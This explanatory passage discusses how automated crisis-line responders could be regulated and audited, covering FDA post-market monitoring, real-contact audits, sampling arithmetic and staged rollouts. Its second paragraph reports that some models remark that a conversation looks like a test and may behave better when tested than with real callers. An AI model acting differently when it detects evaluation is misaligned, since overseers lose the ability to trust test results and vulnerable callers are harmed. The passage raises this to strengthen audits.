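FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies prepare FDA submissions, favors this because a study before launch tests only one version of the product. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen disagreed, telling the FDA committee that developers must deal with a device's changing behavior before approval. For crisis lines, Abrams's argument is stronger where a mistake could be fatal, because monitoring finds a fault only after callers have encountered it. Monitoring is a more reasonable substitute for evidence before launch when a counselor is watching and can repair the damage.

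The audit has to use real contacts. Developers and outside testers have found that the written reasoning of some recent models includes remarks that a conversation looks like a test. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than it does with callers. Tests are easier to detect when simulated users write in tidy paragraphs or reveal one risk factor per message. Even a model that doesn't detect the test may handle simulated callers well and real ones badly, because real callers mumble, joke, disappear for ten minutes and change their story. Simulations are still worth repeating after each update, since they are quick and put nobody at risk.

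Auditors who do not work for the vendor should review a random sample of real conversations, including ones the software rated as safe. Callers deserve to know about this review.

Random sampling catches common faults faster than rare ones. Suppose a crisis line handles 10,000 automated contacts a day and auditors review 100 of them. If an update makes the responder skip the suicide question in 5% of conversations, the auditors will almost certainly see an example on the first day, by which time the fault will have affected about 500 people. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, they have less than a 10% chance of seeing it on any given day. They would need about ten days on average to find an example, and by then the fault would have affected around 100 callers.

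Every copy of an automated responder changes at once, so a faulty update can reach callers across the country within minutes. A crisis line can limit the damage by giving each new version 1% of contacts at first. On a line that receives 10,000 contacts a day, a fault that appears in one conversation in 1,000 would then affect about one caller every ten days instead of ten a day, and auditors could read all 100 of the new version's conversations each day.
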